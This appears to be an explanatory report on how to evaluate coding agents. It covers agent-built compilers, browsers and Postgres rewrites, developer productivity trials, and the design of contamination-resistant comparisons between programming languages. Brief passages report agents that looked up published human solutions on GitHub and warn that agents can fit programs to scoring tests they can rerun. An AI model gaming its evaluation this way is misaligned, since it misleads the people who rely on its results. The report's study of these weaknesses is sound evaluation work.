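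One session searched the internet and wrote factual notes about the Z80 processor. Sanfilippo then deleted that session so that any source code it had found could not influence the next one. A new session worked offline from the notes and some test programs. In 20 to 30 minutes, without any guidance, it wrote 1,200 lines of C that passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two demanding tests of the Z80's instructions. Sanfilippo then told fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex that the code was probably stolen and had them compare it with the main public emulators. The only similarities they found were common patterns and details required by the Z80's design.

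This procedure is stricter about what the agent can read while working, but it doesn't address the criticism of the compiler, because the model had very probably seen Z80 emulators in training. The search for copying is also weak evidence, since the similarity detectors in *Launder-Bench* seldom identified the true source of a rebuilt program.

Sanfilippo also argues that a model reciting its training data would not have failed at the compiler's assembler, because writing an assembler is mechanical work with many public examples. This is evidence against the extreme view that models store everything they see and reproduce it on request, but it is weaker evidence against partial recall. Carlini says that Claude started on the assembler and linker last, so they may have needed more time.

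Sanfilippo suggests a run without the notes, which would have been more informative, but did not have time for it. If the agent had failed the tests, we would know it depended on the documentation. If it had passed, the model must already have known the Z80 well, though we still couldn't tell whether it knew the processor or remembered an emulator.

Sanfilippo's next project, an emulator for the ZX Spectrum home computer, ran the game Jetpac immediately. The agent handled the parts it could check without help, but it needed help with loading programs from simulated cassettes, partly because it could not easily watch the screen while they loaded.

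### A browser that did not compile

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced that its agents, using GPT-5.2, had spent almost a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile and that none of the last 100 saved versions built cleanly. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, soon had the build errors fixed. About a week later, he showed the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably, with JavaScript turned off (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Lin had allowed the agents to save code with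 small errors because up to 2,000 agents were working at once, and insisting on perfect code would have held them all up.

The browser was also only partly built "from scratch". A commenter, nindalf, pointed out that it used existing libraries to read web pages and style sheets, html5ever and cssparser, both from the Servo browser project. It also used Taffy, another existing library, for part of the page layout. The agents had chosen most of these libraries themselves, because Lin's instructions did not say what they had to write. Lin objected that the agents had also built substantial parts of their own, and began removing some of the libraries.

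Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents had done more than connect libraries and had not copied an existing browser, but called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser. This contrasts with the compiler. Several browsers have public source code, so if agents built famous software mainly by reworking what they remembered, this browser should have had a more familiar structure. But browsers are so large that a model may remember little of how one fits together.

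The compiler's agents also had clearer feedback. They could check whether a C program produced the right output, while Lin's agents worked from web standards and compared screenshots with examples. Using more agents did not make up for the less clear feedback. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January, the critic who found that Cursor's code would not compile spent three days with a single Codex agent and produced a 20,000-line browser that displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries.

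Later models have gone further. By November 2026, Rašić had left Claude building a web browser for seven weeks (*AI is building me a web browser*, 2026), and the browser could display an announcement posted on X. Like Cursor's screenshot, this shows that the browser can handle one page, but not how well it handles others.

### Four attempts at Postgres

Michael Malis, who once ran a Postgres cluster holding a petabyte of data, wanted a Rust version of Postgres that agents could safely modify. *Postgres in Rust* (2026) describes four attempts that Malis and Jason Seibel made between April and June. They measured progress with Postgres's own regression tests, which contain about 50,000 queries.

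| Attempt | Method | Tests passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Codex rebuilt Postgres one feature at a time | 96% | Abandoned because its internal structure differed too much from the original |
| 2 | c2rust, a conventional translation program, converted the C code | 100% | 5.3 million lines that agents could not tidy up gradually |
| 3 | Agents rewrote the translated code one piece at a time | Pieces never fully connected | Abandoned with about 10,000 mismatched connections |
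| 4 | The same, but connecting and checking the pieces early | 100% | Released, but about eight times slower than Postgres |

The third and fourth attempts cost about $50,000 each. Agents running Claude Opus wrote most of the released version, which has 1.8 million lines.

Malis had pointed Codex at the Postgres source code from the first day, so the agents in the first attempt could read the original. They still failed to match it when they reorganised it feature by feature. In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, Ruohang Feng, who founded a Postgres distribution, calls this attempt a clean-room rewrite and concludes that translation succeeded where independent work had failed, but the first attempt was not independent of the original code.

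The second attempt shows that the test score alone is a poor measure of agents. A conventional program passed every test after two days' work, but nearly all the code it produced bypassed Rust's memory-safety checks. The agents mainly added code that people and other agents could work with.

Feng compared 18 of the test files with the originals and found them identical, so the score appears genuine. But the released test script runs the tests one after another and doesn't force data onto the disk, so passing them is weak evidence that the database can handle many users at once or recover from a power failure. Malis did not call that version ready for real use.

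Later versions do things that Postgres does not. By December 2026, Malis had reported on malisper.me that a new query engine was up to three times faster than the analytical database ClickHouse on ClickHouse's own benchmark. Memory of Postgres can't explain that speed, though published work on fast databases may have helped. Luu's *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* reports that the project's testing also found bugs in Postgres, including several memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries. Finding these bugs would be useful even if nobody adopted the Rust version.

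### What a single success can and can't establish

One working compiler shows that agents can build a compiler under Carlini's conditions. Calculating a success rate requires counting every attempt, as benchmarks with many programs do, but the people who ran these projects chose their own tasks and decided what to publish. Luu thinks almost all AI rewrites of existing software are of poor quality, and at first trusted Malis's rewrite only because of knowing Malis. Malis's account is unusually informative because it includes the three versions that didn't work out.

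The best results also depended on tests and reference programs that other people had spent decades building. A team with a new product has neither, and tests written by the agent are a poor substitute. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, for example, Claude Fable 5 produced about 5,100 lines of Rust that booted and passed the tests the model had written. If the model had misunderstood how Windows behaves, it could have made the same mistake in both the program and the tests.

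The projects also don't show which programming language suits agents. The compiler, Cursor's browser and the new Postgres are all written in Rust. Lin found that Rust's compiler gave the agents useful feedback, while Sanfilippo thinks Rust made a C compiler harder to write. Both could be right, but neither had agents build the same program in a second language.

### When someone needs a copy

Rebuilding existing software is useful when a team wants the same behaviour in another form. Lattner expects agents to take over much of this work because it is laborious and the existing program shows what the right result is. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, September 2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's coding agent to about 800,000 lines of production Rust. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved from Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to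 Feng, the move cost about $165,000 in tokens and introduced 19 faults.

An agent's memory of the original program does no harm in a migration, so a benchmark that has agents translate existing programs is close to the real job. A team planning a migration can take its scores fairly literally, but should also budget for tests of anything its current tests miss, such as speed or recovery from a crash.

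The team also has to maintain the result. Feng points out that Bun's developers converted their own program, so they already had its tests and users and could fix whatever broke. Malis and Seibel converted Postgres, which other people develop. To stay compatible, they will have to keep up with every change to Postgres by updating a codebase that no person has read from beginning to end.

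## What do reports from real use add?

Reports from real use are better evidence than benchmarks for judging how much time agents save and whether people would keep the agents' work. By early 2026 AI was probably making developers faster, but nobody has measured the gain well. Reviewers would have sent back much of the agents' code from 2024 and 2025 that passed its tests. These reports are poor evidence of which programming language suits agents, because most measured results combine several languages, and in personal accounts the language changes along with the project, the tools and the model.

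### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that AI changed how long a job took, because chance decides when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. For those tasks, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

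The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is now mainly evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their code very well. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured matters more today, because many reports from real use consist only of such beliefs.

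METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were refusing to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose that developer had one such task and nine that took two hours each by hand, on which AI saved 5%. AI would halve the total time for all ten, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer held back the longest task, the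 trial would record a saving of only 5%.

Two other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Other developers ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

A re-analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports METR's suspicion. It estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they held back were probably of that kind.

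METR is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, tasks set by the researchers, and trials in which each developer uses AI either for all tasks or for none. None of these is a complete solution. Tasks set by researchers would again differ from real work, and developers who depend on AI would be even less willing to join a trial if they might have to work without it for the whole study.

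Earlier trials found larger gains. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces the best-known figure, 55% faster, to an experiment by GitHub researchers in which 95 developers built a small web server in JavaScript. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a later field experiment by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The average gain was 26% and came mainly from junior developers.

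The gains were largest on a small new program and disappeared when experts worked on large projects they knew. The tools and the people also differed, so the type of work may not fully explain the difference. Still, most language comparisons test agents on writing a new, self-contained program, the kind of work where AI has looked most helpful.

A trial can also test what people understand afterwards. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the game without the agent, its former users did only slightly better, although they had started from better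 programs. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, but it isn't clear that a stronger agent would help its users understand their code better.

### Code that passed its tests but was not ready

Expert review can show whether a change meets a project's standards. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 past tasks from two of the projects in its first trial, a JavaScript library and a Python testing tool. On average, 38% of the attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core function wrong.

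The reviewers' estimates suggest that code that is not ready can still save time, but developers in the trial, which included the same two projects, took longer with AI. The reviewers estimated that the four passing attempts needed 26 minutes of repair each, and that the average for all 15 was 42 minutes. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task, so the typical flawed attempt would seem to save nearly half the work. One likely reason the trial found otherwise is that the reviewers could compare each attempt with the finished human solution. Their estimates also left out the time a developer spends writing prompts, waiting for the agent and finding out what is wrong.

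The larger review that METR published in March 2026 had a better check on how strict the reviewers were. Four maintainers from three Python projects judged 296 changes by agents without knowing who had written them. They also judged 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 35 points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore came from the reviewers' strictness, which also led them to reject human work that had already been merged.

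The reasons for the remaining rejections ranged from poor style to code that did not solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so late-2026 agents might do better.

### Counting requests and merged changes

Usage records cover far more work than a trial can, but they usually show only what people did, not what would have happened otherwise. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) sorts about 14,000 messages that users of JetBrains programming tools sent to agents in 4,782 sessions by type of request, and compares them with the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

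| Request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | JetBrains users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Add a feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Anything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The last row includes explaining code, planning, reviewing, reorganising and running commands. The table exaggerates the difference somewhat because it counts messages rather than whole tasks. Someone fixing a bug might ask for the fix, then ask a question about the code, then request a review. A language model sorted the messages, and three such models agreed on only 76% of the labels when the researchers compared them.

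About half the sessions had only one message, so a benchmark with one prompt resembles much of real use. A third had at least three messages, and users often moved from one type of request to another. When Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages, the agents' costs roughly doubled, but the number of tasks they solved didn't change consistently. Most language comparisons give the agent the whole job in one or two prompts, so their cost figures are probably too low for people who explain what they want gradually. Nobody has tested whether the extra cost varies by language.

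Slinko and colleagues analysed only the users' messages, so they could not tell whether the agents did the work well. They also found different patterns in three public collections of sessions, so JetBrains users may not be typical.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests (proposed code changes) the adopters would have merged without the tools. From January through April, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers already had other AI tools, so this is the gain from adding an agent to those tools.

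The researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found almost no effect. That makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster than other engineers', but engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have started because they had a lot of suitable work. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them, but a busy week of coding would increase both tool use and merges.

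A merged pull request is also an uncertain measure of useful work. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared changes meant to make software faster, and found that projects merged 57% of those written by agents and 65% of those written by people. The median time to merge was about two minutes for the merged agent changes and more than two and a half hours for the human ones. Two minutes leaves little time for review, so many of the agent merges probably reflect someone's trust in the agent more than the quality of the code.

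Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as worthless AI output. The maintainers closed most of them without a comment or review. When they gave reasons, some had found real faults, but others objected to AI on principle or wrote only that the code looked AI-generated. A low acceptance rate in one language might therefore reflect only its community's dislike of AI.

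### When an agent has to live with its own code

Counts of merged changes don't measure what happens when someone has to change the code again. The most direct evidence on this comes from a benchmark, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which agents write a program and then extend it several times as the requirements grow. One task begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout has to rewrite much of it. At each stage, the agent sees only the new specification and its own earlier code, not the tests.

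*SlopCode Bench* has 36 problems with 196 stages. In the original experiment, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced a fully correct program at 14.8% of the stages, and no model got through every stage of any problem. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark in November 2026, the best result was only 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. The scoring is strict because a stage also fails if the program breaks any earlier requirement, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Agents must also infer edge cases that the specification does not state. When much stronger models barely improve a score, some tests may depend on details that nobody could infer, as happened in SWE-Bench Pro.

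The researchers also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the degree to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every decision the function contains. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions that each have 16 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 together. Erosion is therefore 200/320, or about 63%.

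The agents' programs averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects, so some increase is normal as code ages. Comparing how fast the code decays is harder, because each stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit to a human project may change only a few lines.

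The experiment gives little evidence that untidy code makes later changes harder for agents. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, but its score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models did not score higher with similar improvements in their code. Tidier code may still help people who have to read it, and a longer series of changes might give a different result.

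Newer models write less redundant code. At its highest effort setting on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 16%, slightly below the human average, but its erosion was still 56%.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote the specifications so that agents could use any programming language, but tested only Python to save money. The language comparisons have not settled whether static typing helps when an agent returns to a program to extend it, and running the same problems in a statically typed language would be a good way to find out.

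### What companies report about themselves

Companies know their own work in detail, but they choose which numbers to publish. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents.

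SlopCodeBench gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If 44% of the new lines were redundant, as in the agents' programs there, and 19% of the old ones, as in the human projects, the eightfold increase would shrink to

8 × (0.56 / 0.81) ≈ 5.5.

Anthropic's code may be much tidier than this, and many redundant lines are still useful, so 5.5 is not an estimate of the real increase. It only illustrates how much any estimate depends on a quantity Anthropic did not report. The comparison also spans years in which Anthropic changed in many other ways, and there is no similar company without agents to compare it with.

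DeepSeek tested its own model on its engineers' work (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. DeepSeek's model passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task. The tasks came from real work that was probably private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But DeepSeek chose the tasks and the scoring rules, and it may have discarded the messy tasks. The published pass rates also combine tasks involving Rust, C++ and other technologies.

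The company also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether the model was ready to be their main coding tool. Fewer than 9% said no. The respondents had a reason to answer favorably, because their employer was asking about its own product.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI. That commercial interest does not make the result false. A larger problem is that different people used the two tools. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions, so the gap could come from the divisions' work as easily as from the tools. Comparisons of programming languages in real companies have the same problem. A company that writes its website in Python and its database in Rust cannot learn which language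 suits agents by comparing the two teams.

### Gleam, praised and condemned

Personal accounts are the weakest evidence of how much agents help, but they are often the quickest way to learn about a new problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart might add little value.

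Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold in two or more answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Programmers disagree about whether particular languages help or hinder agents. In the online discussion of Luu's comparisons, one who had used Scala for most of their career called it the worst language for agents. They ranked dynamic languages second worst, because strange bugs crept in as a project grew, and OCaml best. Another programmer was moving from OCaml to Rust because Claude made up for Rust's inconveniences. A third reported excellent results with Django, a framework written in Python, which is a dynamic language.

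Programmers disagreed most sharply about Gleam, a small statically typed language. One was amazed at how well models wrote it, given how little public Gleam code there is. Another found the models dreadful at it because they kept inserting TypeScript and Rust features that Gleam lacks. A third, who had moved from Gleam to Rust and TypeScript around May 2026, was sure that agents were much better at Rust.

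The first two programmers were describing different kinds of tool. The satisfied one used Opus in Claude Code or Sol in Codex, where the agent tests and corrects its code before anyone looks at it. The dissatisfied one mentioned turning off autocomplete, which suggests lines as the programmer types and can't test them. Another commenter pointed out that autocomplete also has to use a small, fast model. The agent may well have made the same mistakes in Gleam and fixed them before the programmer saw them, in which case both accounts are accurate and the tools explain the difference.

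Newer models could also explain the change in results after the move to Rust. Suppose the language made no difference, but the models of early 2026 succeeded on 50% of this programmer's requests and later models on 80%. Someone who used Gleam until May and Rust afterwards would see a 30-point improvement and naturally credit Rust. The code changed too, because the programmer now used one language for the server and another for the browser.

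How people use an agent can matter as much as which agent they use. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a one-day trial in which a few industrial developers used an agent and rated its help as neutral on average. They ignored nearly all of the researchers' specialised instructions, gave the agent no example code from their project, and asked it for changes as small as adding a comma. The agent responded by repeatedly rewriting large parts of the program. The three developers who already used AI at least occasionally each finished one task with the agent, while the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. If these four had been trying a new programming language, they might have blamed the language for their difficulties.

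One of the MirrorCode researchers replied in the same discussion with a controlled result. MirrorCode compared Python, C, Rust, Go, OCaml and Ada on 19 very long tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found little sign that the language affected how often the agents succeeded. Successful programs in Ada took about 25% more tokens than average. The tasks were copies of existing software, so the models may have remembered parts of it. But the tasks and tools were the same for every language, which makes the result far better evidence about languages than the accounts of Gleam.

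### The reports that nobody writes

Even a large number of honest accounts can mislead if some people are more likely to write than others. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 teams use agents with Python and 60% are happy, while 50 teams use them with Gleam and 40% are happy. Python users have little reason to announce that a common choice worked, so perhaps one happy team in a hundred writes about it. Gleam users are often enthusiasts, so perhaps half of the happy teams do. A reader would find six success stories about Python and ten about Gleam, even though a smaller share of the Gleam teams were happy.

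Failures are also underreported, because a team that gives up on an agent after a week seldom publishes its costs, and a program that nobody uses any more produces no bug reports. An author who writes in the first month can count the features but not the faults that appear a year later. Early gains may not last either. For example, Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where the early gain had disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's gain lasted through its four months of data, which is encouraging, but four months is short compared with the life of most software.

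Some of these biases understate AI's benefit and others overstate it. METR's second trial lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, while public success stories leave out many that benefited least. Combining the two would not reliably cancel the errors, because nobody knows how large either one is.

### Does real work avoid the problem of memorised code?

The programmer who raised the objection about memorised code thought experience from real work would be more informative than the experiments. Real work avoids one form of contamination. If a customer reports a new bug this morning, no developer has published the fix, so the model cannot have learned it. The developers Becker and colleagues studied were doing work of this kind.

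In studies that reuse old work, agents can look up or have memorized the published solutions. METR found that several agents had looked up the human solution on GitHub when it reviewed the 18 past tasks, and it excluded those runs. The maintainers' review in 2026 used fixes from SWE-bench Verified, whose published answers models have sometimes memorized.

New work also contains much that is familiar. A company's private program will usually depend on public libraries and include log-ins, payments and database queries like those in thousands of other programs. An agent that has memorized how people normally write these parts will write them faster, and the company gains as much as if the agent had worked them out. Removing every familiar task from a study would make it less realistic for most teams.

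The Django user's excellent results, for example, may partly reflect what models have memorized about Django. GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from Django's release notes, and disguising well-known Python projects lowered agents' scores. That memorization is a lasting advantage for a team building a website with Django, but a team with its own private framework could choose Python after reading the same praise and get little of the benefit.

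However, a model's familiarity with a project's code does not guarantee that developers will work faster. The projects in METR's first trial were public and mature, so the models had probably been trained on much of their code. The developers, who were even more familiar with the projects than the models were, still worked more slowly with AI.

A report from real use can therefore mislead in the same way as a benchmark when the reader's software is less familiar to the model than the software in the report. Few reports describe the code in enough detail for a reader to judge whether this is the case.

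## How can a comparison be designed so that memorised code does not decide it?

An experimenter can have agents write famous and little-known programs of similar difficulty in every language, then check whether the gap between the languages changes. If the gap stays the same, memorised code may have raised the scores but has not decided the ranking. With 100 famous and 100 little-known programs, this experiment could detect only large changes in the gap.

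### Choosing famous and little-known programs

The experimenter first needs to know how widely each program's code is published. GitHub stars are easy to collect but a poor measure of this. *FormulaCode* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing code, found that agents did best on moderately popular projects, worse on those with 133 to 202 stars, and worst on those with 6,371 to 10,343. Memorisation alone would not produce this pattern. Popular projects may have had fewer easy improvements left.

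Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counting how often public GitHub projects mentioned each problem from two puzzle websites. After allowing for difficulty, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on problems with more mentions, but only on those published before the models' training data ended. If the often-mentioned problems had just been easier, the pattern should have continued after that date.

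A language comparison needs a separate count, for each language, of the public versions of each test program. A program with a dozen public versions in Python and none in OCaml would favour Python because the agent may have memorised the Python code, an advantage it wouldn't have when writing new software. Searching for public versions takes time and will miss some.

The little-known programs can be private, or newer than the models. They must be about as hard as the famous ones, and matching difficulty takes a lot of work even for tiny tasks. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), people wrote 1,000 new problems that matched a well-known public set in the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading ones scored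 about the same. Even so, *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody matched.

Programs are harder to match than arithmetic problems. An experimenter could pair them by the length of their specifications and the number of commands and libraries needed, then ask engineers to estimate how long each would take to write. New programs also need new specifications and tests, and they are useful only until they appear in training data.

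### Changing arbitrary details

A check that takes less work is to change some details of a famous program. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes how to do this for short problems by changing one core element of a known solution, rewriting the description to match, and having programmers confirm that the new problem is equally hard.

The specification for a Git copy might require the history to list the oldest commit first, whereas Git lists the newest first. The experimenter would then run a new test for the changed order and Git's own test. If a program fails the new test and passes Git's, the model probably relied on its knowledge of Git instead of the specification, though not necessarily on memory of Git's code.

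The expected results must change too. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) gets them by using software to run the altered code and record what it does, so no model has to predict them. The change should also be equally easy to make in every language, and Endoh's replacement hash function may not have been. Passing the new test doesn't rule out memorisation, because an agent can restyle remembered code and then make the documented change.

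### Hiding the tests but not the requirements

The agents should never see the tests used for scoring, but they should be told that such tests exist, because telling them made the programs in Luu's experiment less brittle. Hidden tests matter more for large programs. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests check them in combination. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size.

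*Relic* (2026) offers a useful rule: an experimenter may hide test cases but not requirements. If the specification asks for JSON files, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file but can't also require YAML. To find tests that break this rule, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) has two models from different families rate each task from its specification and tests alone. It flags a task if both find a serious mismatch. Loosening a strict test can let wrong programs through, so the experimenter should try the new version on both correct programs and programs known to be wrong.

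The scoring software should be tested before any agent runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) recommends checking that a run that does nothing fails and that both the reference solution and an acceptable alternative pass. A language comparison should repeat these checks in every language. Testing the scorer with a correct Rust program would have exposed Endoh's path error before anyone drew conclusions about Rust.

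Hiding tests deprives the agent of feedback that a programmer would normally have. In some conditions of *Building to the Test* (2026), agents can run the scoring tests but see only each test's name and whether it passed. An agent that runs them repeatedly can still fit its program to them, so a comparison that gave agents this access would need a second set of tests that they can't run.

### Isolating runs and checking for copies

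Each run should start in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access and no files from earlier runs. The experimenter should test the languages in random order, so that a fault or a change in the service partway through doesn't affect only some of them.

The model and harness must stay the same throughout the comparison. *InfraBench* (2026) records the exact version of both and excludes services that pick a model automatically, because the model can change without notice. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that scores can also vary drastically with computing resources and sampling settings.

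Without internet access, agents can't download libraries, so the experimenter has to choose which ones to install. A poor choice will look like a weakness of the language, as could have happened with Luu's Haskell setup. The best safeguard is to have someone who knows the language check each setup, which gets expensive with a dozen languages.

After the runs, the experimenter can measure containment, the share of an agent's code that also occurs in the original. The comparison should also include public versions in the other languages, because the agent may have memorised one of those. This check takes little effort, but it misses copied code that has been restyled. The experimenter can then leave out the most heavily copied programs and see whether the ranking changes.

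### Asking for changes afterwards

Once the program works, the agent should have to change it. Memorised code helps less as the requirements become more different from those of the original program, especially if the original's developers never made the same change.

Staged tasks like those in *SlopCodeBench* would suit this phase because they work in any language. *SlopCodeBench* carries the agent's own code from one stage to the next, since replacing it with a reference solution would free the agent from the consequences of its early decisions.

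They also score each stage without the tests from earlier stages, which raises GPT-5.5's result from 14.8% to 28.1%. A language comparison should report both figures, so that one early mistake doesn't decide the result. Later stages are also more expensive, with the last stage of a problem costing 2.2 times as much as the first on average.

### Reading the results: an invented example

Suppose agents write 100 famous and 100 obscure programs, matched for difficulty, in both Python and OCaml. The table shows three invented outcomes. Pass rates are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

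| Invented case | Famous: Python, OCaml | Obscure: Python, OCaml | Effect of fame | Effect of language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory helps both equally | 90, 84 | 75, 69 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Memory helps OCaml more | 90, 84 | 75, 55 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| Memory helps Python more | 90, 84 | 70, 78 | 13 | −1 | −14 |

The effect of fame is the average drop in performance from famous to obscure programs. The effect of language is Python's average lead over OCaml. The interaction is Python's lead on obscure programs minus its lead on famous ones, or G(unfamiliar) − G(famous).

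An experimenter who tested only famous programs would see 90% and 84% in all three cases. When memory helps both languages equally, the scores are 15 points higher than a team writing something new should expect, but Python's six-point lead is real. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) relied on a similar argument when comparing methods for mathematics, where any contamination was expected to affect every method in much the same way and so leave the comparisons mostly intact. That assumption needs testing for programming languages, because the amount of public code differs so much between them.

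When memorisation helps OCaml more, most of Python's lead disappears on the famous programs. In the case where it helps Python more, Python leads on the famous programs even though OCaml leads by eight points on the obscure ones. The average effect of language is then −1, which wrongly suggests a tie. A team writing new software should compare the languages on the obscure programs alone.

A positive interaction can also arise because scores can't exceed 100%. Python's rise from 75% to 90% triples its odds of success, from 3:1 to 9:1. Tripling OCaml's odds would raise its pass rate from 55% to about 79%. Python's lead would then shrink from 20 points to 11, even though memory had multiplied both languages' odds by the same factor. This would account for about nine of the 14 points in the second case. The experimenter should therefore check whether the interaction remains when measured in odds.

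### How many programs are enough?

With 100 tasks per language and an average pass rate of 80%, the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant at the 5% level is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. Here 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, the 2 is there because both languages' scores are uncertain, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for the 5% level.

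The formula assumes one run per task and independent results, but results for tasks from the same project are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large.

The formula also does not account for the chance of missing a real difference. If the true difference were 11 points, about half of such experiments would miss it. The true difference would have to be about 16 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of finding it. Finding a five-point difference with the same 80% chance would take about 1,000 tasks per language.

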